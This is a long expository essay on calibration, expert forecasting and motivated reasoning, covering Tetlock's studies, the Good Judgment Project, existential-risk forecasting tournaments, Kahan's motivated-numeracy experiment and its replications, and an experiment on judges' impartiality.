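Experts who know something about a subject can still score poorly if they are overconfident. Suppose an expert's favourite among three answers comes true 55% of the time, when a random choice would be right 33% of the time. The Brier score adds up the squared errors on the three answers, so lower is better, and giving each answer an equal probability always scores 0.67. If the expert gives her favourite 80% and the others 10% each, she averages 0.69, which is slightly worse. If she gives it 55% and splits the rest equally, she averages 0.60, which is better.

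### Experts with one big idea

Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, and on average experts forecast no better in their own field than outside it. Their style of thinking did matter. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms to divide the experts into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and try to fit everything into it, and foxes, who know many small things and take ideas from anywhere. Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and better at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not.

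The average effect of expertise was close to zero partly because knowledge affected the two groups in opposite ways. Tetlock reports in the book that foxes gained a little from knowing a subject well, while hedgehogs did worse on the subjects they knew best, especially when they predicted far ahead. He told WNYC Studios that these hedgehogs were using their knowledge "very selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions". Kunda's work suggested this result, because knowledge gives experts better arguments for conclusions they already favour.

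*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) gives some of Tetlock's figures for all experts, hedgehogs and foxes combined. The average expert was overconfident by 12 percentage points. Experts were overconfident by more than 20 points when they made long-term forecasts in their own field, and by about 3 points when they made short-term forecasts outside it.

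Tetlock could not assign people to become experts or hedgehogs, so the cause is uncertain. He had the same people forecast inside and outside their specialties, which makes it unlikely that the specialists were worse forecasters in general. But people have more at stake in their own field, where they have published opinions that colleagues remember. A hedgehog might also become overconfident without wanting any particular answer. Kahneman found that confidence depends on how coherent a story is, and someone who knows one theory and many facts can tell a very coherent one.

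Collins reports that the average of all hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average of all foxes' forecasts beat only about 70% of individual foxes. The two averages were about equally accurate. Hedgehogs held many different big ideas, so their extreme forecasts erred in different directions and largely cancelled out when averaged.

A few hedgehogs also made brilliant predictions. Tetlock's example is Winston Churchill, who warned as early as 1933 that Britain could not coexist with Nazi Germany. Churchill also opposed self-government for India and once compared Gandhi to Hitler because he saw both men as threats to the British Empire, but people remember his warning about Germany much better.

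### What experts said when they were wrong

Tetlock asked many of the experts what they made of the outcome. He describes their replies in the book and in a chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*. Experts whose predictions had failed used seven main defences:

- The conditions for the prediction never held. A government that was supposed to recover after radical economic reform had not really reformed.
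- Something from outside, which nobody could have foreseen, upset a sound prediction.
- It almost happened. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded.
- Only the timing was off, and the event is still coming.
- Politics is too unpredictable for one failed forecast to mean anything.
- It was the right mistake to make. Overestimating a country's weapons, for instance, is safer than underestimating them.
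- The prediction was reasonable, and an unlikely event simply occurred.

Friedman (2025) points out in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that when a general expects to win a battle and loses, it is hard to know whether he judged badly or had bad luck. The usual solution is to judge many predictions together, as with rain forecasts.

Tetlock also checked the excuses in other ways. Experts who had narrowly missed wanted credit for it, but almost none of them gave rivals the same credit. This is the best evidence of motivated reasoning, because an expert who sincerely thought near misses should count would apply the rule to everyone. Hedgehogs who said that long-term trends would prove them right believed in different trends, so most of them had to be wrong. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for errors on the side of caution, the hedgehogs still trailed the foxes.

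The defences reduced what experts learned. In some cases Tetlock had asked them beforehand how likely an event was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if it was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the amount by which they should change their minds. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view, and thinks an event has a 90% chance if she is right and a 30% chance if she is wrong. If it doesn't happen, her odds of being right fall from 4 to

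4 × (0.10 / 0.70) ≈ 0.57

which means she should now be only 36% sure. When events surprised them, foxes moved about 59% of the distance that the rule required and hedgehogs 19%. In this example a typical fox would end up 54% sure and a typical hedgehog 72% sure. In some exercises hedgehogs became surer of the view that had just failed.

Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. An expert who misremembers this way won't need to excuse her forecast, because she believes it was nearly right.

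Experts can't easily fix this by imagining more possibilities. Tetlock asked some of them to break a question, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, into dozens of detailed scenarios and judge the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 158%, and 209% among foxes. After the experts scaled their numbers back down, foxes forecast no better than hedgehogs. Writing down one reason against an answer had helped Koriat's participants, but considering so many scenarios made the foxes' forecasts worse.

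### Half a million scored forecasts

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament. It covered much the same subjects as Tetlock's study, but its questions had closing dates and unambiguous answers, such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the five competing research groups, the Good Judgment Project. After two years it was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

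Moore and colleagues analysed the project's first three years, in which 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. The volunteers could change their forecasts at any time. The project gave each day's forecast a Brier score once the outcome was known, and ranked forecasters on leaderboards under names they had chosen. It paid them $150 to $250 a year for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

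The project randomly assigned some people to work alone and others to online teams of about 15 strangers. It also gave some people in both groups an hour of training before they began. This taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where possible and beware of overconfidence.

| Condition | Average confidence | How often right | Overconfidence in points |
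|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted the whole year. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence, as in the laboratory experiments, although accuracy also rose slightly. Working in teams mainly made people more accurate. Moore and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, because discussion often makes groups more extreme. They suggest that these teams worked because accuracy was the members' only goal and they didn't need to get along.

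Moore and colleagues' summary puts overconfidence at about 3 points, but the averages in their results, 65.4% confidence and 63.3% accuracy, are 2.1 points apart. Much of that gap came from forecasts made with complete certainty. Forecasters said 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, and 84% of those forecasts were right. They alone would add about 1.2 points to average overconfidence. Keren's amateur bridge players had made the same mistake far more often.

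Each year the project also picked out roughly the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams with each other. If their success had been mostly luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average, but Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that it stayed high for two years running. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Some of this may be due to the teams, which gave superforecasters talented and hard-working new colleagues.

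### How much of the improvement came from scoring

Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 points and forecasters in the tournament by about 3, but scoring may not explain the difference. The experts in his earlier study were also overconfident by only about 3 points when they made short-term forecasts outside their own field, and they had no leaderboard. Most of the tournament's forecasts were similar to these. Its questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, and the project did not choose people for their expertise on the topics.

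Forecasters in their third year of regular scores were also no better calibrated than those in their first, and Moore and colleagues write that calibration was good from the outset. If feedback had taught forecasters to be calibrated, they should have taken some time to learn. Expecting to be scored may have made them careful from the first day, but all of them expected it, so there was no unscored group to compare them with.

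Selection partly explains the good averages, even though Moore and colleagues left the superforecasters out of their analysis for the second and third years. About a quarter of the ordinary volunteers had a PhD, and many spent several hours a week on the news for very little money. They could also skip questions. Someone working alone who skipped a question received the median score, so he had a reason to answer only when he thought he could beat it.

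The volunteers had less to gain from bold claims than television pundits do. According to a summary of Tetlock's book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, the more overconfident experts tended to be more prominent in the media. So the tournament differed from the earlier study in forecasters' incentives as well as in how often they learned the results.

The distance of the events may matter both because distant events are harder to predict and because forecasters wait longer to learn the outcomes. Difficulty alone doesn't have to cause overconfidence. Weather Service forecasters stayed about as well calibrated three days ahead as one day ahead, by giving fewer extreme probabilities. Tournament forecasters were similarly less confident early on and more confident as a question's closing date approached. The exceptions were people who claimed near-certainty early, and they were wrong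 especially often. Tetlock's experts apparently didn't lower their confidence enough for distant events, and they had few chances to learn how much lower it should have been.

In 1988 and 1997, experts estimated the chances that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and three colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. Nobody had received quick feedback on either topic, but nuclear weapons were easier to predict. Building a bomb takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can read, whereas a border can move after a sudden collapse. Expertise can therefore improve long-range forecasts even without quick feedback, if the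 subject changes slowly enough.

### Four months of argument about the end of humanity

By 2022 superforecasters had a track record on short-term questions that most experts lacked, though most superforecasters didn't have the experts' specialist knowledge. That summer the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October they estimated the risks from artificial intelligence, engineered diseases, nuclear war and other threats, and tried to persuade one another.

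Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the organisers let participants earn money by writing persuasive explanations and by correctly predicting what other participants would say. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

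Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they looked for evidence to confirm their views as the danger of an embarrassing result receded. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits the second explanation. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

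The same pattern could arise without any such bias. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will be harmless for years and then very dangerous will make short-range forecasts that look ordinary. The researchers' explanation also has to account for the superforecasters, who did not change their views either.

The format may have discouraged people too. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled losing motivation, often waiting more than a week for replies, and struggling to follow other people's notes. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those most committed to the subject.

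In a smaller follow-up study, the two sides had a better chance to talk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a group of worried experts who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics, mainly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe, a term not used for the earlier figures, meant that humanity would die out or lose its future for good. Together they searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds the most, but again neither side moved much. They expected that learning the answer to one of their best questions would close the 20-point gap by about one point. They disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030, so if they were right about the one point, neither side was stubbornly ignoring evidence that could settle the matter.

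### The first results on AI

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Tetlock's experts had lost to a rule of the same kind decades earlier.

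The experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the level AI systems actually reached on three standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
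| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, so both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. All four failures stemmed from one fast improvement in language models, so they shouldn't be counted separately. Similarly, in Kadane and Lichtenstein's argument, one fact about gold backgrounds decided the answer for all 40 paintings.

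The experts also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. According to CXO Advisory, experts in Tetlock's original study had overestimated the probability of change from the status quo. The experts in the 2022 tournament may have been right about AI partly because they expected a lot of change in general, and AI did change a lot.

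The Forecasting Research Institute found no reliable correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions, which covered the next three years, and their estimates of long-term risk by 2100. The results are therefore little evidence of who is right about extinction. More questions will have answers in 2030, including some on AI.

### Answering to an audience

Political experts who defended failed forecasts already had to answer to other people, as did the volunteers who posted reasons for their teammates. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed experiments on what people do when they expect to justify themselves. They concluded that people become self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also have a legitimate reason to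 ask, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people reach their judgments than in any particular conclusion.

People who know what their audience thinks tend to agree with it. People who have already committed to a position tend to bolster it, producing more arguments for it and fewer against it. In an experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989), people who expected to discuss their political views with a stranger thought about both sides if they had not yet stated a position. Those who had just stated one became more rigid.

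Hedgehogs are in nearly the worst situation on this account. They have publicly committed to their views, and Tetlock told WNYC Studios that they usually belong to movements whose members will help them find excuses. The Good Judgment teams came much closer to the favourable conditions. Participants in the extinction tournament also had to explain themselves to strangers, but they recorded their forecasts before the arguments began, and many had held their views for years. Lerner and Tetlock's review gives reason to expect that they would bolster their existing views.

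Early laboratory work supported holding people accountable for how they reached a judgment rather than for whether it proved right. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people who had to explain their procedure were better calibrated than people who did not, but holding people accountable only for results did not improve calibration. The worry was that pressure for results makes people anxious and attached to their earlier choices without teaching them a better method.

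The Good Judgment Project later tested both kinds of accountability over ten months with more than a thousand forecasters. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues report in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017) that forecasters who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, and that the difference grew over time. People have little chance to learn from their results in a single laboratory session, which may be why this difference did not show up in the early experiments. But forecasters who answered for their reasoning wrote explanations that better helped other people forecast accurately. A third group, who answered for both, forecast more accurately than the reasoning-only group and shared knowledge better than the results-only group.

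## Numerate partisans reading politically charged data

Tetlock's hedgehogs did worst on the subjects they knew best, but he couldn't control whether events fit their theories. Experimenters who show people invented data can make the same numbers support gun control for some readers and count against it for others, and then see whether people who are good with numbers use their skill in both cases.

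In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on 1,111 American adults. They first used nine short problems to measure each person's numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. The average participant solved 3.7 of the problems.

### A table that most people misread

Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes. Researchers had supposedly given it to one group of patients and not to another, and counted how many in each group had improved after two weeks.

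| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants then had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't.

The correct method is to compare recovery rates, and by that measure the patients who used the cream did worse. Of the 298 who used it, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't use it (84%). Comparing raw counts gives the wrong answer. The cream seems to help if the 223 users who got better are compared with the 75 who didn't, but this ignores the untreated patients. It also seems to help if the 223 are compared with the 107 untreated patients who got better, but this ignores the fact that more than twice as many people used the cream.

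Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. For other participants, they swapped the two column headings, so the cream worked but the shortcuts suggested it did harm. Even in the more numerate half of the sample, only 48% read the skin-cream table correctly. Among people who solved at least seven of the nine problems, 75% did.

### The same numbers about guns

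The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a table comparing cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen or risen in the following year. Kahan and colleagues again swapped the headings for half of these participants. Each participant saw only one of the four versions, and 59% of participants across all four chose the wrong answer.

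Kahan and colleagues expected the most numerate Democrats and Republicans to disagree most about the table. They thought that people read evidence in ways that protect their standing among those who share their values, which is a directional goal in Kunda's sense, and that numerate people are better equipped to do this. If people instead disagree about gun control because they reason badly about evidence, the most numerate partisans should disagree least.

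In the study's statistical model, less numerate partisans (three problems solved) were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't. For highly numerate partisans (seven solved), the gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps has a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points. The skin-cream table produced no meaningful difference between the parties.

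The gap grew because numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer was welcome. This table shows how many points more likely a highly numerate person was to read the data correctly than a less numerate person with the same politics:

| | Right answer welcome | Right answer unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |

Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people were more likely to stop thinking when they liked the answer. The shortcuts always pointed to the wrong answer. Even highly numerate people tended to accept it when it was welcome, but when it wasn't, they looked again and had the skill to find the mistake. Less numerate people may have looked again too, but they were less likely to work out the rates.

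Unlike the hedgehogs' knowledge, numeracy did not make either side less accurate in this experiment. It had an estimated benefit in all four cases, although the two smaller estimates could easily be due to chance.

### Knowing enough to argue back

Political knowledge could have a similar effect when people weigh arguments. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested this in two experiments on affirmative action and gun control with 262 students at Stony Brook University. They measured political knowledge with 17 questions, such as what share of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto, and compared the top third of students with the bottom third. They asked the students to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students.

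In one task, students chose eight of 16 arguments to read, knowing only which organisation had made each one. The most knowledgeable students chose their own side's arguments 70–75% of the time. Those who opposed gun control read an average of six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from their opponents.

In another task, all the students rated the same four arguments for a policy and four against it. Knowledgeable students rated their own side's arguments as stronger and spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to write down what they had been thinking. Their thoughts about arguments they disagreed with were mostly objections, and knowledgeable students wrote the most objections. On average, knowledgeable students also held more extreme views after reading the balanced set than before.

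The comparisons between more and less knowledgeable students rest on small groups, usually about 20 people per issue in each experiment. Their results are also inconsistent. In the first experiment, the least knowledgeable students judged the gun-control arguments as one-sidedly as the most knowledgeable did.

Surveys of the wider public show a related pattern. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines on several contested scientific topics. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2022) compares such patterns to a funnel, because the gap between liberals and conservatives on climate change and stem cell research widens as education increases.

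The gap between partisans can widen even as both sides become more accurate. *Understanding factual belief polarization* (2022) notes that highly educated people are less likely than others to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, even though political ideology predicts their views most closely. Suppose 60% of less educated liberals and 40% of less educated conservatives accept the consensus, compared with 90% of educated liberals and 45% of educated conservatives. Education would then have more than doubled the gap, from 20 points to 45, while making both sides more accurate.

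Surveys also can't show that educated partisans misread evidence. Such partisans may follow politics more closely and know better what their own side thinks, or may have heard more of its arguments.

Insight into how well one interprets evidence may have the opposite effect. *Contested science* (2021) reports that people with more of this insight are less likely to become more extreme after reading evidence. Calibration and resolution measure something similar, so knowing when one might be wrong could limit polarization even if numeracy does not. In that study, only about 12% of people became more extreme in their views on climate change, and 9% in their views on nanotechnology.

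### Attempts to repeat the gun-control result

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite ten independent teams that tried to replicate Kahan's finding. One team, in Australia, reproduced it, six did not, and three found mixed results.

They place *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, in the mixed group. The study had 3,000 participants, and its researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, count it as a failure to replicate because numeracy and political ideology did not generally interact as Kahan's account predicts.

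Some studies have not found that political bias grows with numeracy. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans data about immigration policy. People read the data in ways that suited their politics, but highly numerate people were no more polarized than others. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) found no such bias. Its 1,114 participants read tables on subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever side the data supported.

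In a 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, a supporter asked whether one of the failed replications was convincing. Kahan and Ellen Peters, another of the original researchers, argued that small samples of whoever was easy to recruit would not represent ordinary Americans.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, which one of the original researchers had already confirmed was suitable. Each participant read a table about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. The four numbers in the table were the same as in Kahan's experiment.

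People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better than others by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them, so numeracy left that gap essentially unchanged.

On gun control alone, the pattern was the reverse of Kahan's. The gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people, although the difference between these gaps could be due to chance. Only about 470 people read the gun table, somewhat fewer than in the original experiment, so the study is weaker evidence about guns than about political topics in general. Taxation was the only topic that looked like Kahan's result, and the difference there could also be due to chance.

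The finding of political bias has therefore held up better than the claim that numeracy makes it worse. The bias doesn't appear on every topic, but it appeared in a large representative sample and was equally large at every level of ability. Kahan's result might still hold for particular issues at particular times, since he collected his data in spring 2013 and Stagnaro and colleagues collected theirs in January 2022.

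### Expecting an answer without wanting it

Even the bias that remains may not be motivated. Democrats and Republicans differ not only in what they want to be true about gun control but also in what they expect to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this undermines experiments in which the same study reaches a welcome conclusion for some readers and an unwelcome one for others, because the welcome conclusion is usually also the one the reader expects.

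Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a gun ban reduces crime, and therefore an 80% chance that a study of the ban will show this. She doesn't mind which answer is right. She glances at the table and knows from experience that her first impression of a table is right 70% of the time. Before she looks, her odds that the study shows a fall in crime are 4 to 1. If the table seems to show a fall, Bayes' rule raises them to

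4 × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 9.3

She is now 90% sure and has little reason to check. If the table seems to show a rise in crime, her odds of a fall are

4 × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7

She now thinks there is a 63% chance that she has misread the table, so it makes sense to look again.

The tables in Kahan's experiment always give a wrong first impression. If a reader expects the ban to reduce crime and the table seems to show a fall, she stops there and gets the answer wrong. If it seems to show a rise, she checks the numbers and gets the answer right if she is numerate enough. A reader who expects the ban to increase crime will make the opposite mistakes. Numeracy would then widen the gap between the two readers, as it did in Kahan's experiment, even though neither prefers one answer to the other.

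Kahan's own data show that expectations matter. Participants with average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed crime rising than when it showed crime falling. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this difference, and suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban to be ineffective.

Yu and Opfer asked 1,000 adults what effect they expected before showing them the data. When Yu and Opfer classified people by party and ideology, numeracy did not increase political bias. But in an unplanned analysis, the accuracy of more numerate people depended more on whether the data fitted their expectations. This also happened with the nonpolitical data about skin cream.

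But some of their other results are hard to explain. People read the skin-cream data correctly 61% of the time when it contradicted their expectations, but only 37% when it agreed with them. Neither wishful thinking nor ordinary trust in one's expectations would produce this overall pattern.

Stagnaro and colleagues also measured what people already believed. Accounting for these beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9 percentage points to 8, while agreement with prior beliefs had a separate effect of 6 points. Prior beliefs therefore seem to explain some of people's errors but not the whole partisan gap. The rest could be due to motives or to other beliefs the researchers didn't measure.

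The two explanations can also overlap. Someone may expect gun bans to work because she has spent years choosing what to read the way Taber and Lodge's students did. She could then apply Bayes' rule perfectly to a belief she first adopted because she liked it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still treats several questions about motivated reasoning as open.

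### No penalty for misreading the table

Bridge players lose points when they misjudge a contract, but people who misread one of these tables never learned of their mistake and faced no penalty for it. Yu and Opfer, for instance, paid participants $1 for taking part. Kahan's participants each saw only one table, so they had no chance to notice a pattern in their errors.

Kahan and colleagues think that citizens are in much the same position. One person's opinion about gun control has practically no effect on crime, but she may lose friends or even work if she expresses an opinion her group rejects. They argue that it can be rational for her to believe what her group believes, even though everyone suffers when whole groups ignore the evidence.

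This explanation fits ordinary life better than it fits the experiment. The participants answered questions online about an invented study, and their friends had no reason to find out what they said, so the explanation works only if participants were following a habit learned elsewhere. Some may also have understood the table and given their party's answer anyway. Because there was no penalty for a wrong answer, researchers can't easily tell whether one came from party loyalty or from misreading the table.

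Yu and Opfer improved people's answers without feedback by showing some participants the data as shaded lines of equal length, which made the rates easy to compare. This raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 56%, with no clear difference between political and neutral questions. People who had seen the lines first also did somewhat better on the table afterwards, getting it right 50% of the time. The lines apparently helped people read the data without specifically reducing political bias.

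The numerate participants were also not experts in Larrick and Feiler's sense. They were good at short math problems, but nobody had tested how well they usually interpreted medical trials or crime statistics. So the experiments provide little evidence about criminologists, who read such tables for a living and whose colleagues check for mistakes, or about judges, whom Kahan tested in a separate study.

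## Judges, philosophers and hired forensic experts

Judges seldom find out whether a ruling was right. The losing side can appeal, but a higher court only gives another legal opinion, usually months later. Moral philosophers never learn the answer to a dilemma, and a psychologist whose report helps keep an offender locked up can't discover whether he would have offended again. All of them are also practised at building a case. If experts need quick feedback to improve, and skill in argument helps people defend what they already want to believe, then expertise should give these professionals little protection from bias and might make it worse.

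### The same law for friends and opponents

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested this prediction by asking 253 American state judges, about half from trial courts and half from appeal courts, to rule on two invented cases. They gave the same cases to 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

In the first case, a group had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve on the Mexican border. The law forbade depositing junk or other debris there, and the question was whether usable containers counted as debris. Half the participants read that aid workers had left the water for migrants entering the country illegally, and the other half that construction workers had left it to drink while building a border fence.

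In the second case, a police officer leaked confidential information about a private citizen without realising that this was a crime. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" violated the ban on such disclosures, so participants had to decide whether he needed to know about the ban or only what he was disclosing. He had told a family-planning centre that a job applicant was hiding that he belonged to a group opposed to its work. Some participants read that the centre gave out information on abortion services, and others that it counselled women against abortion.

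The identities of the aid workers, builders and centres didn't affect what either law meant. Kahan and colleagues measured participants' values with four questions about equality and the role of government. They then estimated how many percentage points more likely participants were to find a violation when that ruling suited their values than when it didn't.

| Group | Water containers | Leaked information | Average, with margin of error |
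|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 | 16 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 | 15 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 | 5 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 | −5 | −5 ± 12 |

Among members of the public who favoured social hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% thought the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% thought the builders had. Among people with the opposite values, the figures were 52% for the aid workers and 74% for the builders. The judges did not divide in this way in either case.

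When Kahan and colleagues asked about two issues outside the law, the dangers of climate change and of legal marijuana, judges and lawyers split along much the same lines as everyone else. The judges therefore had strong political outlooks, and legal training had not made them impartial in general.

The margin of error is consistent with a small bias among judges, of up to about seven points. Kahan and colleagues calculated that their result was 20 times as likely if judges had no bias as if they had a bias of ten points. But this ratio is so high partly because the judges' estimate happened to fall below zero, which neither hypothesis predicts. If the estimate had been exactly zero, the same method would have given a ratio of about four. When no bias was compared with a bias of five points, the ratio was only 2.7.

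### What could take the place of feedback

The judges are the strongest counterexample to the idea that experts need fast feedback to avoid bias, at least when the bias comes from wanting a particular answer. The researchers did not ask the judges how sure they were, so the experiment provides no evidence about overconfidence.

Kahan and colleagues explain the result with an idea from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who wondered why lawyers agree so often when legal rules are so vague. He thought training and experience gave them a "situation sense", an ability to recognise what type of case they had and which of its features mattered. This resembles Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition. It also fits the rulings, since the public split almost evenly on most versions of the two cases, but clear majorities of both lawyers and judges decided that the water containers were not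 debris and that the officer had broken the law.

If Llewellyn was right, lawyers still need some feedback to acquire this sense. If a student argues that builders deserve more leniency than aid workers, a teacher may immediately say that this is irrelevant, and a judge may say the same to a lawyer who tries it in court. Such feedback teaches people which arguments the profession accepts, and that may be enough to stop them from favouring their own side, although it can't show whether a ruling was just or had good effects.

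The law students' results fit this explanation, since their bias was about half as large as the public's. But the estimate for students is so imprecise that they could have been as biased as the public or not biased at all. Some of the students also attended Harvard or Yale, whose students differ from the public in many ways besides legal training. Kahan and colleagues argue that good critical reasoners should be more prone to political bias, which would make the students' partial resistance more impressive. That argument depends on findings like the one from Kahan's numeracy experiment, which most later studies have not reproduced.

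An earlier experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci offers some support for the effect of training. They asked judges and law students whether a court should admit studies of the death penalty's deterrent effect. The students' rulings depended on their own politics, but the judges' did not.

Judges may also be careful because a higher court can reverse them. Reversals give them some feedback, but it is slow and comes only when the losing side appeals. Fear of reversal can't easily explain why the lawyers did about as well as the judges, since lawyers don't issue rulings. But lawyers do lose cases when they misjudge what a court will accept, so the courts may have taught them indirectly. Lawyers learn the profession's norms and the habit of ignoring irrelevant facts at the same time, and the experiment can't show which of the two protects them.

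### How judges vote in real cases

Judges seem to follow their politics in some real cases. In US federal appeal courts, judges' votes are related to the party of the president who appointed them. Kahan and colleagues argue that studies reporting this link exaggerate the influence of politics.

First, people rarely go to court when they know they will lose. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes, and judges of both parties would agree on 980 of them. The people in those 980 disputes can foresee the result, so they settle. The other 20 are uncertain and reach a court, where judges split along party lines in ten. A researcher who studies court records will find a political split in half the cases, although it affects only 1% of the disputes.

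Second, the law sometimes requires judges to use their values. American antitrust law forbids "restraint of trade" without defining it precisely. Justice William Douglas read it as a way to keep economic power dispersed, while Robert Bork, a law professor who became a judge, thought it should protect consumers. Each man's reading matched his politics, but both interpreted the law openly and in ways that other lawyers considered legitimate, unlike a judge who rules against someone because he helps migrants.

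Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't rule out political bias in the cases that reach court. The first can even work in the other direction. If lawyers know that most judges in a court lean the same way, they may drop cases that the lean would hurt, and the court's records will understate the bias. How much a judge's politics matter also depends on who else is on the panel. A sincere legal philosophy shouldn't change with the panel, although a colleague's argument might persuade a judge.

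The two invented cases also resembled the 980 disputes more than the 20, because most lawyers and judges agreed on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that judges can ignore the politics of a case when their profession largely agrees on what the law requires. It is much weaker evidence about cases that divide the profession. When Redding and Reppucci asked whether the death penalty was constitutional, a question that calls for moral judgment, the judges' answers did follow their politics.

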